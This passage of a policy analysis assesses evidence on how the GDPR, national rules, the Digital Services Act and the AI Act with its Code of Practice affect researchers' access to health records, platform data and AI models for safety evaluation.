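Finland has unusually complete health registers, and researchers need a permit to use them. In *European health regulations reduce registry-based research*, Brück, Sanmark and colleagues (2024) asked the country's five university hospitals how many permits they had granted for research on existing records. The study nominally covers 2014 to 2023, but four hospitals supplied comparable figures only from 2016, and the fifth, Turku, only from 2020.

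The median number of permits fell from 152 a year in 2016–2017 to 131 in 2018–2019, with a low of 121 in 2018 and a partial recovery to 138 in 2019. These appear to be figures for a typical hospital, since the four hospitals together granted about 500 a year. Brück and colleagues conclude that the GDPR had no conclusive effect. That is fair, but the figures don't rule out an effect. The median fell by 14%, close to the 18% fall in drug companies' Phase II trials, and two years of data on each side are too few to distinguish a fall of that size from chance.

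The number fell much more after Finland's Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data began to affect permits in 2020. The four hospitals had granted between 497 and 573 permits a year before the Act, and they granted 234 in 2023.

To estimate the effect, Brück and colleagues fitted a straight line to each hospital's counts up to 2019 and extended it to 2023, which gave a combined prediction of 587 permits. Some applications had moved to Findata, the central authority that the act created, so they also counted 78 permits from there (its total of 99, minus a share for Turku). Subtracting the hospitals' 234 permits and Findata's 78 from the prediction leaves a shortfall of 275 permits, or 47%.

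This calculation counts each Findata permit once, although the average one covered between 2.2 and 2.6 university hospitals. In one of their graphs, Brück and colleagues multiply Findata's permits by the number of hospitals to make the counts comparable. Doing the same here, with an average of 2.4, makes the shortfall much smaller. It shrinks again if permits would have stayed at their earlier median of 517 instead of growing:

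| Method | Expected permits | Hospitals' permits | Findata's permits | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 587 | 234 | 78 | 47% |
| Findata permits counted per hospital | 587 | 234 | 186 | 28% |
| The same, with no growth after 2019 | 517 | 234 | 186 | 19% |

Permits fell in every version of the figures, but the drop may be less than half the published estimate. The study's significance test doesn't settle how large the drop was. The hospitals' count fell every year from 2020 to 2023, and the reported p-value of 0.042 is the 1-in-24 chance that four numbers in random order would be descending.

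Permits for other medical research, such as studies with patients or tissue samples, also declined between 2016 and 2023, but the changes did not coincide with either law, which makes a general slump in research a less likely explanation. However, Brück and colleagues did not compare Finland with another country, and the pandemic began in the same year as the new permit system. They also acknowledge that researchers may have applied for fewer but larger permits to avoid paperwork. The study is moderately good causal evidence about the Finnish act but only descriptive evidence about the GDPR.

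### What the Finnish act required

Lawmakers intended the act to make research easier as well as safer, with Findata as a one-stop shop for anyone who needed data from several registers or from private healthcare providers. Hospitals could still grant permits for their own records. In practice the act added several steps:

- Researchers needed a data permit as well as the study permit that had previously been enough.
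- When Findata granted the permit, it and the register holders prepared the data. The researchers could not take part, but they could have to wait longer and pay for the work.
- Researchers had to analyse the data in an audited computing environment. Only nine qualified, all of them in Finland, so partners in an international study would have had to move all their data there.
- They paid fees to apply, to add a colleague to an existing permit and to use the computing environment.

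A study could comply fully with the GDPR and still be impossible under the act. Brück and colleagues blame this on the act's use of the same procedures for every project, regardless of risk. Under the GDPR alone, a hospital could have adjusted the safeguards to the risk.

In a 2021 survey of 430 doctors, 79% said getting a permit had become more complicated, 64% said research had become more expensive, and 42% said they had not started a study because of such problems. Doctors with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is better evidence of what went wrong than of how often it did.

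Finland has since loosened the act. Most of the changes took effect on 1 May 2026, according to the law firm Dittmar & Indrenius. Researchers who need data from several public bodies can now apply either to Findata or to each body separately. Findata can allow them to use a computing environment abroad after assessing the risks of each case. The reform makes fees more transparent but doesn't lower them. In January 2026, the act also stopped covering register data for clinical trials and studies of medical devices, as the Finnish medicines agency, Fimea, announced in *Amendments to the Act on the Secondary Use* (2025).

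Permit counts for 2026 and 2027 could show whether these changes help. If permits recover while the GDPR stays the same, there will be much stronger evidence that the original act caused the decline. The results will also matter outside Finland, because the European Health Data Space relies on national permit authorities and secure computing environments too. This EU law will apply to most research uses of health data from March 2029.

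### A simpler procedure in France

France, by contrast, loosened its rules. Researchers who wanted national insurance and hospital data used to need approval from both a committee and the data protection authority. Under a reform that began in 2017, projects that follow the authority's guidelines need only the committee's approval.

Looten and Simon's *Impact Analysis of the Policy for Access of Administrative Data in France* (2020) covers 802 requests made between January 2008 and September 2019. It reports that the yearly median rose from 21.5 to 203. This exaggerates the change, because 21.5 is the median for the whole decade up to 2017, when requests had already reached 74. Requests then jumped to 257 in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, and there were 203 in the first nine months of 2019.

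The "before" group includes only requests involving insurance data, and much of the jump came from other requests. The later median for requests involving insurance data was only 70 a year. Schools and research centres made about 10 requests a year before the reform and about 25 a year after it, but their share of all requests fell because private companies' requests grew much faster. Their total fell from 98 to 59 because the first period is several times as long as the second, while companies' total rose from 26 to 227. These yearly rates assume that the dividing date falls in 2017. Looten and Simon give August 2018, but their yearly counts already add up to 342 by the end of 2017, more than the 293 requests they place before the reform, so the division must fall in 2017.

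These figures are descriptive. The national reform and the GDPR came too close together for anyone to separate their effects, and a growing interest in health data could explain part of the increase. Still, they show that access to records can expand under the GDPR when a country simplifies its own procedure. In Finland, permits fell after the national procedure became more demanding. The two sets of counts measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared, but they suggest national rules matter at least as much as the GDPR.

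### Transfers to the United States

Simpler national procedures don't help when the obstacle is a conflict between European and foreign law. The best-known example involves the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency and a major partner of European researchers.

The parties to a data transfer may not change the GDPR's standard contract clauses. Private American universities can usually sign them, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) said that it could not because they conflicted with federal law. In one project, American researchers objected to clauses that would have made them compensate their partners for certain losses, let a foreign body audit their systems and placed them under the jurisdiction of foreign courts. The NIH also could not use the transfer scheme that the EU's Court of Justice struck down in 2020, because it was open only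 to organisations overseen by certain US regulators.

Three networks of European academies collected examples in ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM's *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research* (2021):

- Denmark's Statens Serum Institut asked the NIH to return blood and other samples from a study of diabetes risk, and refused to send further data.
- A study of two rare nerve diseases, with 20 sites in the United States and one each in France and Germany, lost almost two years to legal negotiations. About five related studies had similar problems.
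- Researchers at University College Dublin split one study into a European and a non-European part and combined only the results, which can make the statistics less precise.

The report's most quoted figure is that the GDPR had stalled at least 40 NIH studies of cancer risks. The academies took this number from a 2020 article by Robert Eiss, an NIH official. One can't turn 40 into a rate without knowing how many comparable studies went ahead or how many would have stalled anyway. The figure is anecdotal evidence, although the legal conflict behind it is well documented.

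The body of the academies' report gives about 5,000 as the estimated number of all ongoing projects between the NIH and European countries. The academies did not know what proportion of these shared data, so the figure is at most an upper limit on the number of projects affected by the problem. The report's summary nevertheless states that the problem had affected more than 5,000 joint projects.

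According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian US think tank, the number of new NIH-funded clinical trials in France, Germany, Italy and the UK was 47.5% lower in 2018–2019 than in 2015–2017, while NIH-funded trials in the United States rose by 20.7%. Compared with growth at the American rate, the European shortfall was 57% (1 − 0.525/1.207). Trials from all funders rose by 17.5% in the four European countries, so the drop in NIH-funded trials was not part of a general decline.

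This pattern fits an obstacle specific to the NIH, but the article gives neither raw counts nor margins of error. If the NIH funded only a few dozen trials in these countries, a handful of decisions could account for much of the fall. The comparison also counts all of 2018 as "after" the GDPR, though the law applied only from late May, and it includes the UK, which was preparing to leave the EU. The evidence is therefore descriptive, with a rough control group. The article's survey of experts is weaker still, because only 32 of the 400 people contacted replied.

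### Why permission on paper is not enough

Some projects struggled even without transferring data to America. A Danish, Swedish and Norwegian group set out to develop personalised treatment for rheumatoid arthritis using existing registers and more than 20 sample collections. *Legal obstacles jeopardise research in personalised medicine* (Glintborg, Hansson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the partners needed more than 20 legal documents and spent more time on GDPR compliance than on research.

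This is one group's account of its own experience, so it is anecdotal, but it shows how paperwork can grow with the number of partners. The documents included agreements between pairs of organisations. If every pair needs its own agreement, five organisations need 10 and ten need 45.

Glintborg and colleagues blame the way institutions interpreted the law "rather than the GDPR per se". Participants in a 2022 interview study, *Enablers and barriers to the secondary use of health data in Europe*, similarly said that the same research remained possible but had become slower and more complicated. Lawmakers could therefore respond with guidance and standard contracts instead of a new law, but the cause of the delay makes little difference to a researcher whose grant runs out during the negotiations. *Reality Check*, a 2025 paper on the European Health Data Space, says that meeting all legal and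 ethical requirements takes one to two years in practice.

An institution has good reasons to be more cautious than the law requires. In an invented example, a hospital's lawyer is 98% sure that sharing some records would be lawful, and a mistake would cost the hospital €500,000, so the expected cost is €10,000. The study would be worth €200,000 to future patients, but the hospital would gain only €5,000, so it refuses. If clearer guidance made the lawyer 99.5% sure, the expected cost would fall to €2,500 and the hospital would agree.

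ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM say that fear of breaking the rules can lead researchers to abandon projects, reduce their scope or never start them. In a news article on their report, *Data protections rules ‘harming EU leadership’ in health research, says report* (Science|Business, 2021), a FEAM policy officer observed that big universities can find lawyers while small ones may lack the resources. Nobody has measured this difference for health research, but it matches the evidence that the GDPR cost small firms proportionally more.

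Different readings of the law make the problem worse, because the strictest partner can block a whole project. In *Factors that influence data sharing through data sharing platforms*, a 2021 interview study, a researcher described trying to renew an expired agreement with an Australian group. One institute's legal team insisted on a particular version of the EU contract clauses, which the other's said it could not sign. Partners in a European research consortium on sudden cardiac arrest found that data protection officers and ethics committees also interpreted the requirements inconsistently (*Towards trust-based governance of health data research*, 2023). *Joining efforts to improve data quality and harmonization*, a 2024 editorial, reports that a stricter interpretation in the Nordic countries made sharing data for cancer research especially difficult there. Cancer registries in those countries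 now use software that analyses each country's records locally, so they don't have to pool them.

Some of this caution is justified, because health records can reveal a great deal even without names, and patients' support for research depends on confidentiality. These studies measure the burdens on researchers and provide almost no evidence about the harm to patients that the restrictions prevented. Still, so many separate accounts describe overly cautious institutions that the problem is probably common, though its overall effect on the amount of research is unknown.

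The same incentives should exist wherever a safety researcher needs someone else's approval. For example, a university's legal department may have to decide whether a project falls within the AI Act's research exemptions. The department would share the blame for a mistake but get little credit for a useful finding. We should therefore expect some universities to delay or refuse work that the AI Act allows, particularly while its wording is new and guidance is scarce. These problems should be most common in projects that involve several institutions in different countries. This prediction relies on an analogy with health research, which should be weaker for projects that involve no personal data.

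### Which work counts as research

An exemption for scientific research is also hard to use if nobody knows what scientific research is. The GDPR's articles do not define it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a definition as part of the data omnibus. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, quotes the text, which covers research that can "also support innovation", including technological development and demonstration. The work would have to:

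- add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways
- aim to contribute to society's general knowledge and wellbeing
- follow the ethical standards of its field

Research could qualify even if it also served a commercial interest.

The two members of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal disagree about its definition of research. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, favours a broad definition based on the OECD's concept of research and development. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, would limit it to autonomous work in the public interest and remove the sentence on commercial interests. Other members would delete the definition because they fear that companies would use it to escape the GDPR's stricter duties. Wyber, writing for a group that represents researchers and libraries, replies that without a definition regulators and courts would have to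 keep deciding case by case what counts as research.

EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add wording on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Four days later, the Parliament had not yet adopted a position (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

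In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November, Science Europe, an association of research organisations, welcomed the progress in the Council's text but argued that the definition of research should depend on what researchers do and which methods they use, regardless of the expected contribution to innovation. It asked lawmakers to ensure that the definition covers basic and exploratory research, as well as reproducibility research, which repeats earlier experiments to check their results and may produce no innovation.

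The most important amendments for AI safety concern whether AI development counts as scientific research. Some would confirm that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems can count, while others would exclude the development, training or optimisation of AI. A university group that trains a small model on real conversations to study how harmful behaviour arises could qualify under the first set of amendments but lose the GDPR's research provisions under the second. Kaljurand's version could also make it unclear whether companies that test models for a fee qualify, even when they publish their findings. These groups would not automatically have to stop work, but they would need to justify it under the GDPR's ordinary rules, and cautious data holders would have one more reason to refuse them data.

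## Outsiders' access to large companies' systems

Most studies of hospital records pose little risk to the hospital, but a technology company has more at stake when researchers want its data to find out whether its product harms people. If the company refuses on data protection grounds, outsiders can't easily tell whether the law prevented it from sharing the data or was only an excuse. AI safety researchers face the same problem, because only developers can give them records of how people use a model or let them test it before release.

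### Facebook's promised data

In 2018 Facebook promised academics data for studying its influence on elections and democracy. Social Science One, a new organisation led by Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, would manage access. The main dataset would describe links shared on Facebook, including who had viewed or liked them and whether fact-checkers had assessed them. King and Persily expected the work to take about two months, but it took 20, according to Axios' *Facebook finally gives researchers access to promised data* (2020).

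In a January 2019 blog post quoted by Poynter (2019), a US journalism institute, Social Science One attributed the delay to Facebook's need to comply with the GDPR, similar laws elsewhere and a consent decree, a binding settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Facebook then faced a deadline at the end of September 2019, after which the project would have ended. About two weeks before the deadline, it released a first dataset, which Social Science One described as 32 million links with figures on how often people had shared them publicly. A fuller version followed in February 2020, with 38 million links and more than 10 trillion numbers, according to King and Persily's announcement, *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*.

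Facebook had also added random noise to the numbers, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody could work out what any one person did. If the noise typically moved each count up or down by 100, a link with 50,000 views might appear to have 49,900 or 50,100, which hardly matters. But a link that 60 people in a small age group viewed might appear to have 160 views, or −40. Such noise does the most damage to research on rare content and small groups.

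It can also hide real relationships. Suppose a researcher uses the noisy counts to predict something else, such as voter turnout. In a simple regression, the estimated effect shrinks to

true effect × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true counts and N is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the researcher finds only half the true effect. Anyone who knows how much noise the data contain can correct for this, and Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, provided methods for the Facebook data. The correction removes the bias but can't restore the lost precision.

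It is impossible to say how much of the 18-month overrun was due to the GDPR. The consent decree also gave Facebook reason to withhold data, as did the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which Facebook data collected by an academic ended up with a political consultancy. The dataset was worldwide and Facebook held all of it back, including American links, so there is no unaffected group for a difference-in-differences comparison. The case is anecdotal evidence that data protection law can contribute to delay and to less useful data.

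### The Supervisor's opinion

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that advises the EU's institutions, doubted that privacy was the main reason for such refusals. *A Preliminary Opinion on data protection and scientific research* (2020), which the EDPS published a month before the fuller Facebook release, called corporate secrecy a major barrier to social science. Facebook had restricted outside access to its data in 2018, which prevented researchers from tracing how conspiracy theories and hate speech spread between accounts. In December 2019, Social Science One's European advisers complained that they still lacked adequate access.

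The Supervisor reasoned from how companies treated the same data in other contexts. Their privacy policies gave them wide freedom to use and share personal data, and often mentioned research as a purpose, yet few companies gave researchers any. The Supervisor concluded that they had no business incentive to make the effort, and that this explained their reluctance better than data protection did. The GDPR's research provisions could cover nonprofits and companies as well as universities, as long as the work followed the ethical standards of its field and aimed to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing. (The definition of research in the data omnibus uses similar wording.)

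This reading of the companies' incentives is plausible, but the opinion cites no internal documents or other direct evidence of their motives. A data protection authority also has an interest in showing that data protection law isn't to blame. The GDPR permits such sharing but doesn't require it, and the Supervisor recommended a debate on when the public interest could justify access to privately held data.

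### A legal right to data

The EU created a right of access for outsiders in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. The right applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission can fine the companies that run them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the law (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

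Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public on its service. For internal data they must first become "vetted researchers". The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025):

1. The company publishes a catalogue of its data. Researchers may also ask for data that the catalogue leaves out.
2. The researchers apply through an online portal. They must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need it to study a "systemic risk" in the EU. They also have to disclose their funding. (Systemic risks here include harm to elections, public health, minors and mental wellbeing, so the term is broader than in the AI Act.)
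3. The regulator in the country where the company is established decides. If it approves, it sends the company a formal request that specifies the data and how to provide it, for example on a secure server.
4. The company can ask for changes. Commercial interests aren't automatically a reason to refuse, but they may justify stricter security.
5. The company provides the data and explains how to read it.

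Under the regulation, a company is legally obliged to share the data once a regulator has sent the request, and this obligation gives it a legal basis under the GDPR for sharing it. The researchers still need their own legal basis and must assess the privacy risks.

### No approvals in the first ten months

The portal opened on 28 October 2025, three years after the EU adopted the law. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had obtained data by then, a Commission official said in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). In mid-September, regulators had still not approved any application for internal data, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, summarised in *Making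 Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch already has vetted access to study Google's AI-generated search summaries. But AlgorithmWatch says only that it filed a request in the first week.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer sought TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened and were refused on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven criteria. They had not even proved that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority.

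The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, refused the request, so TikTok never had to answer it. The team had applied through the Dutch authority, but that authority's assessment was only advisory, and the decision fell under Irish law because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. The Irish regulator will also decide most other applications, since it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered at the time (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025).

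Goanta and Iamnitchi don't blame the regulator. They applied before it published its guidance, and they accept that such sensitive data calls for a high burden of proof. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure for the whole university, involving its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This work is itself a compliance burden, created by a remedy for an earlier one. Most of it is the same for an organization of any size, so it would be hardest on small nonprofits, and a separate application for each platform adds to it.

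Researchers have had a right to platforms' public data since 2023, and the companies have been the main obstacle to using it. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reports that in the first year platforms stalled requests, used inconsistent forms and supplied poor data. The Commission eventually fined X, formerly Twitter. It found that X had set restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews, imposed tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting public data automatically, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

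### Italy suspends ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority used the GDPR to block ChatGPT, which remained unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train the system, and nobody had accused Italian users of misusing it.

The ban was unusually easy for economists to study because it applied to one country from a known date. They could use difference-in-differences to compare software developers in Italy with developers who still had access.

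It was unclear beforehand whether the ban would have any effect. ChatGPT was less than five months old, and Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, noted that nobody had reliable data on how widely people used it. In a later paper on the ban, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they noted that Italian developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. The ban can therefore show only what developers lost without ChatGPT while other AI tools were still available.

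A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that the productivity of developers in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. Italians also searched much more often for "VPN" (virtual private network), a tool that can make a user appear to be in another country. Searches returned to their earlier level once the ban ended. The search data cover all internet users, so they don't show how many developers got around the ban.

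Any developers who kept their access would make the estimate too low, because the study counts them as having lost ChatGPT. If 30% of the developers had kept their access and lost no productivity, productivity would have fallen by 8.7% / 0.7 = 12.4% for the other 70%. The figure is also dated. Developers rely on AI far more now than they did in early 2023, so a similar ban would probably reduce their productivity more.

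A safety researcher who tests the public version of a model would lose access in the same way. Workarounds would help less, since a university is unlikely to approve a study that depends on evading a regulator's order. But such bans are rare, and this one was short. Companies' refusals to grant access are probably a much more common obstacle.

### Prohibition or excuse?

The cases differ in who decided and in what researchers or users could do about it:

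| | Who decided | What would have restored or opened access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | A regulator, which applied the GDPR | Changes by OpenAI that satisfied the regulator, or a court ruling |
| Facebook's link data | Facebook, which cited the GDPR and other rules | A decision by Facebook |
| Internal data under Article 40 | A regulator, which can order the company to share | An application that meets the legal criteria |

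The right remedy depends on why a company refuses access. If the law really forbids it, lawmakers have to change the law. If the company is willing but afraid of making a mistake, guidance or a standard contract may be enough. These remedies won't help much if the company doesn't want outsiders to see the data, because it will find another reason to refuse.

Italy is the only clear case of a prohibition in the evidence, because its regulator issued a public order. Facebook eventually shared its data without any change to the GDPR, so the law can't have forbidden every form of sharing, but it may have forbidden the form that researchers wanted. No court or regulator ruled on that, and the months of work on privacy tools suggest that Facebook's concern was at least partly genuine.

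Some evidence also suggests that platforms have used privacy as an excuse to restrict access. According to Bruns, Weller said that platforms had opposed the new access rules by arguing that their data was too sensitive for researchers, while regularly selling the same data to customers. X restricted access even to public posts, for which privacy is a weaker argument. But X's conduct is weak evidence of Facebook's motives several years earlier.

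Article 40 of the Digital Services Act could provide a better test of whether the GDPR is the real reason companies refuse to share data. Under Article 40, a company can no longer object that it has no legal basis for sharing. A company that was only worried about the GDPR would probably now cooperate quickly, while one that was reluctant for other reasons would probably ask for repeated changes to requests or deliver poor data. Nobody can run this test until regulators approve some requests. For now, there is fairly strong evidence that companies use data protection law to justify refusals, but only weak evidence of how often they would have agreed without it.

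### Access to AI developers' data

The Commission designated ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, and those rules will apply by January 2027 (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). A university group that wants chat logs to study dangerous advice to people in distress could then apply for them as vetted researchers, because mental wellbeing is among the risks the law covers.

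The group might not get the logs it needs. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unclear whether the rules also cover ordinary conversations, in which the model often doesn't search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If OpenAI disagrees, the first applicants may have to wait for the Commission or a court to decide.

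Even a broad reading of the access rules would leave out much AI safety research. Companies that test models for a fee would struggle to show their independence from commercial interests. The Commission's examples of data that researchers can request include user interactions and the results of tests on new features, but not a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Access to models before release depends mainly on developers and the Code of Practice.

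Some frontier developers will probably cite the GDPR when they refuse to share conversations, and their security duties under the AI Act when they refuse deeper access to a model. The social media cases give moderate support to the prediction about conversations. The prediction about models is more speculative, because the risk of theft or misuse gives developers a stronger reason for secrecy than Facebook had. Researchers could look for signs that these legal reasons are excuses by comparing what a developer withholds from them with what it gives contractors and business partners under the same laws.

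## What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

When a developer cites the AI Act to refuse outsiders access to a model, it will usually mean the chapter on general-purpose AI models, which includes security duties. The same chapter also gives developers a reason to grant some outsiders access, because the Code of Practice calls for external evaluators.

### Duties of every model provider

The European Commission uses a rough threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations) during training to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its online edition of the amended law, gives the provider of such a model four main duties:

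- Keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect copyright holders' refusals to let others mine their work.
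- Publish a summary of the content used for training, following the AI Office's template.

Providers that release a model openly, including its weights, are exempt from the first two duties unless it is a systemic-risk model.

Outside researchers gain little from most of these requirements. The technical documentation would be most useful to them, but it goes only to the authorities. The training summary is public, although a summary can't show whether a particular dangerous document was in the training data.

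### The most capable models

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. A common approximation of this number is 6 × the model's parameters (its learned numbers) × the tokens (fragments of text) it was trained on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to

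6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24,

just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would reach 1.2 × 10^25 and be over it.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will cross it. The provider can argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument, and it can also designate models that nobody has reported.

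The law then adds four duties, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces. The provider must:

1. evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
2. assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
3. record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
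4. protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion

The independent experts who led drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these extra duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it. The law allows the Commission to do so, but if it is slow, rules written for a few very rich companies will gradually extend to much smaller ones.

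US state laws reduce this problem by adding tests of a developer's size. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold, and Illinois's SB 315 targets large frontier developers too. The EU has no revenue test, so a small company with a large enough model has nearly the same duties as Google. None of the four laws covers a small safety lab that only tests other people's models.

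### Fines and powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). The €15 million ceiling applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, and for one that earns €50 million a year it would be 30% of turnover. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small provider is unlikely to face the maximum. But the GDPR's similar ceiling seems to have made websites with few European visitors especially cautious, and the AI Act's could do the same to small model providers.

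The AI Office can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance (Article 91). It can also demand access to a model to test it. A provider that gives misleading answers or refuses access can be fined for that alone. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's release, or withdraw or recall the model. It can also settle a case by making the provider's commitments binding.

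These powers may create some work for independent researchers. The Commission has drafted rules for choosing and involving independent experts in its model evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The AI Act does not explain in detail what an adequate evaluation is or when a risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice fills this gap. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, applies only to systemic-risk models. A developer that follows it goes through these steps:

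1. It writes a safety framework, which defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. It also estimates when its models will reach the next level. The framework must be final two weeks before the model's release at the latest.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
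3. It tests the model for each risk, including with open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests. If they aren't, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.
5. It sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision and includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. It doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing the model.
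6. After release it monitors the model. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report at least every six months.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

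The code also requires developers to protect models against theft and unauthorised access, including by insiders, which gives them a legitimate reason to refuse some requests from researchers. But the requirement doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so developers can't use it to justify secrecy about older, weaker models.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small companies, for which the safety chapter probably has no practical effect. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. These three companies have the same legal duties for any model they place on the EU market, but must show the Commission in some other way that they comply.

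A signatory can use the code of practice to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission has to take the signatory's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The AI Office can still conclude that a signatory broke the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as offering a presumption of conformity, but only harmonised standards can provide one.

### When developers must use external evaluators

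The code has separate rules for the evaluators who contribute to a developer's main risk assessment and for those who study a model after its release:

| | Main risk assessment, at least before release | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Qualified independent evaluators | An "adequate number" of independent evaluators, chosen by published criteria |
| What they get | Access adequate for the tests, which can include the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | Free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
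| When the developer can do without them | The model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator | The model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable |

According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), evaluators for the main risk assessment need relevant technical expertise, academic or professional, and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules; a developer that uses no outside evaluator has to justify this in its Model Report.

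The exception for developers that can't find an evaluator could matter a great deal, because established evaluators are already short of staff. If the AI Office accepts this claim without expecting much of a search, new groups may not get a chance, and the market would stay as concentrated as it is now.

Free access after release is more promising for universities and small nonprofits because it lets them study a version of the model without most of its safeguards, which ordinary customers don't get. But only the model access is free, so researchers still have to pay for their own time and equipment. The code also lets the developer decide how many evaluators are adequate and write the criteria for choosing them. It goes further than the GDPR's research provisions, since a signatory normally has to give somebody access, but no particular group can insist on being chosen.

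Signatories also promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. For example, they may not sue an evaluator or block its account. The promise holds as long as the evaluators:

- don't deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission
- don't deliberately access or misuse confidential user data in violation of EU law, and delete any they come across as soon as they legally can
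- don't deliberately endanger public safety
- don't use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

That procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days (about six weeks), except in exceptional cases. Developers also may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission. Such training would make the tests useless for later models.

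This protection should reduce the fear of liability that made many institutions overly cautious under the GDPR. But as a promise in a voluntary code, it does not bind prosecutors, other companies or developers that haven't signed. It also appears to cover only evaluators who have been given access by a developer. A researcher who tests a public chatbot through an ordinary account may still break the developer's terms of use.

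Small companies that provide systemic-risk models can put less detail in their Model Reports, make one board member responsible for overseeing risk, and ask the AI Office for help with monitoring and external access. Few small companies build such models. These allowances don't help small organisations that test the models, because those organisations' costs depend on what developers demand of them.

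### What compliance costs

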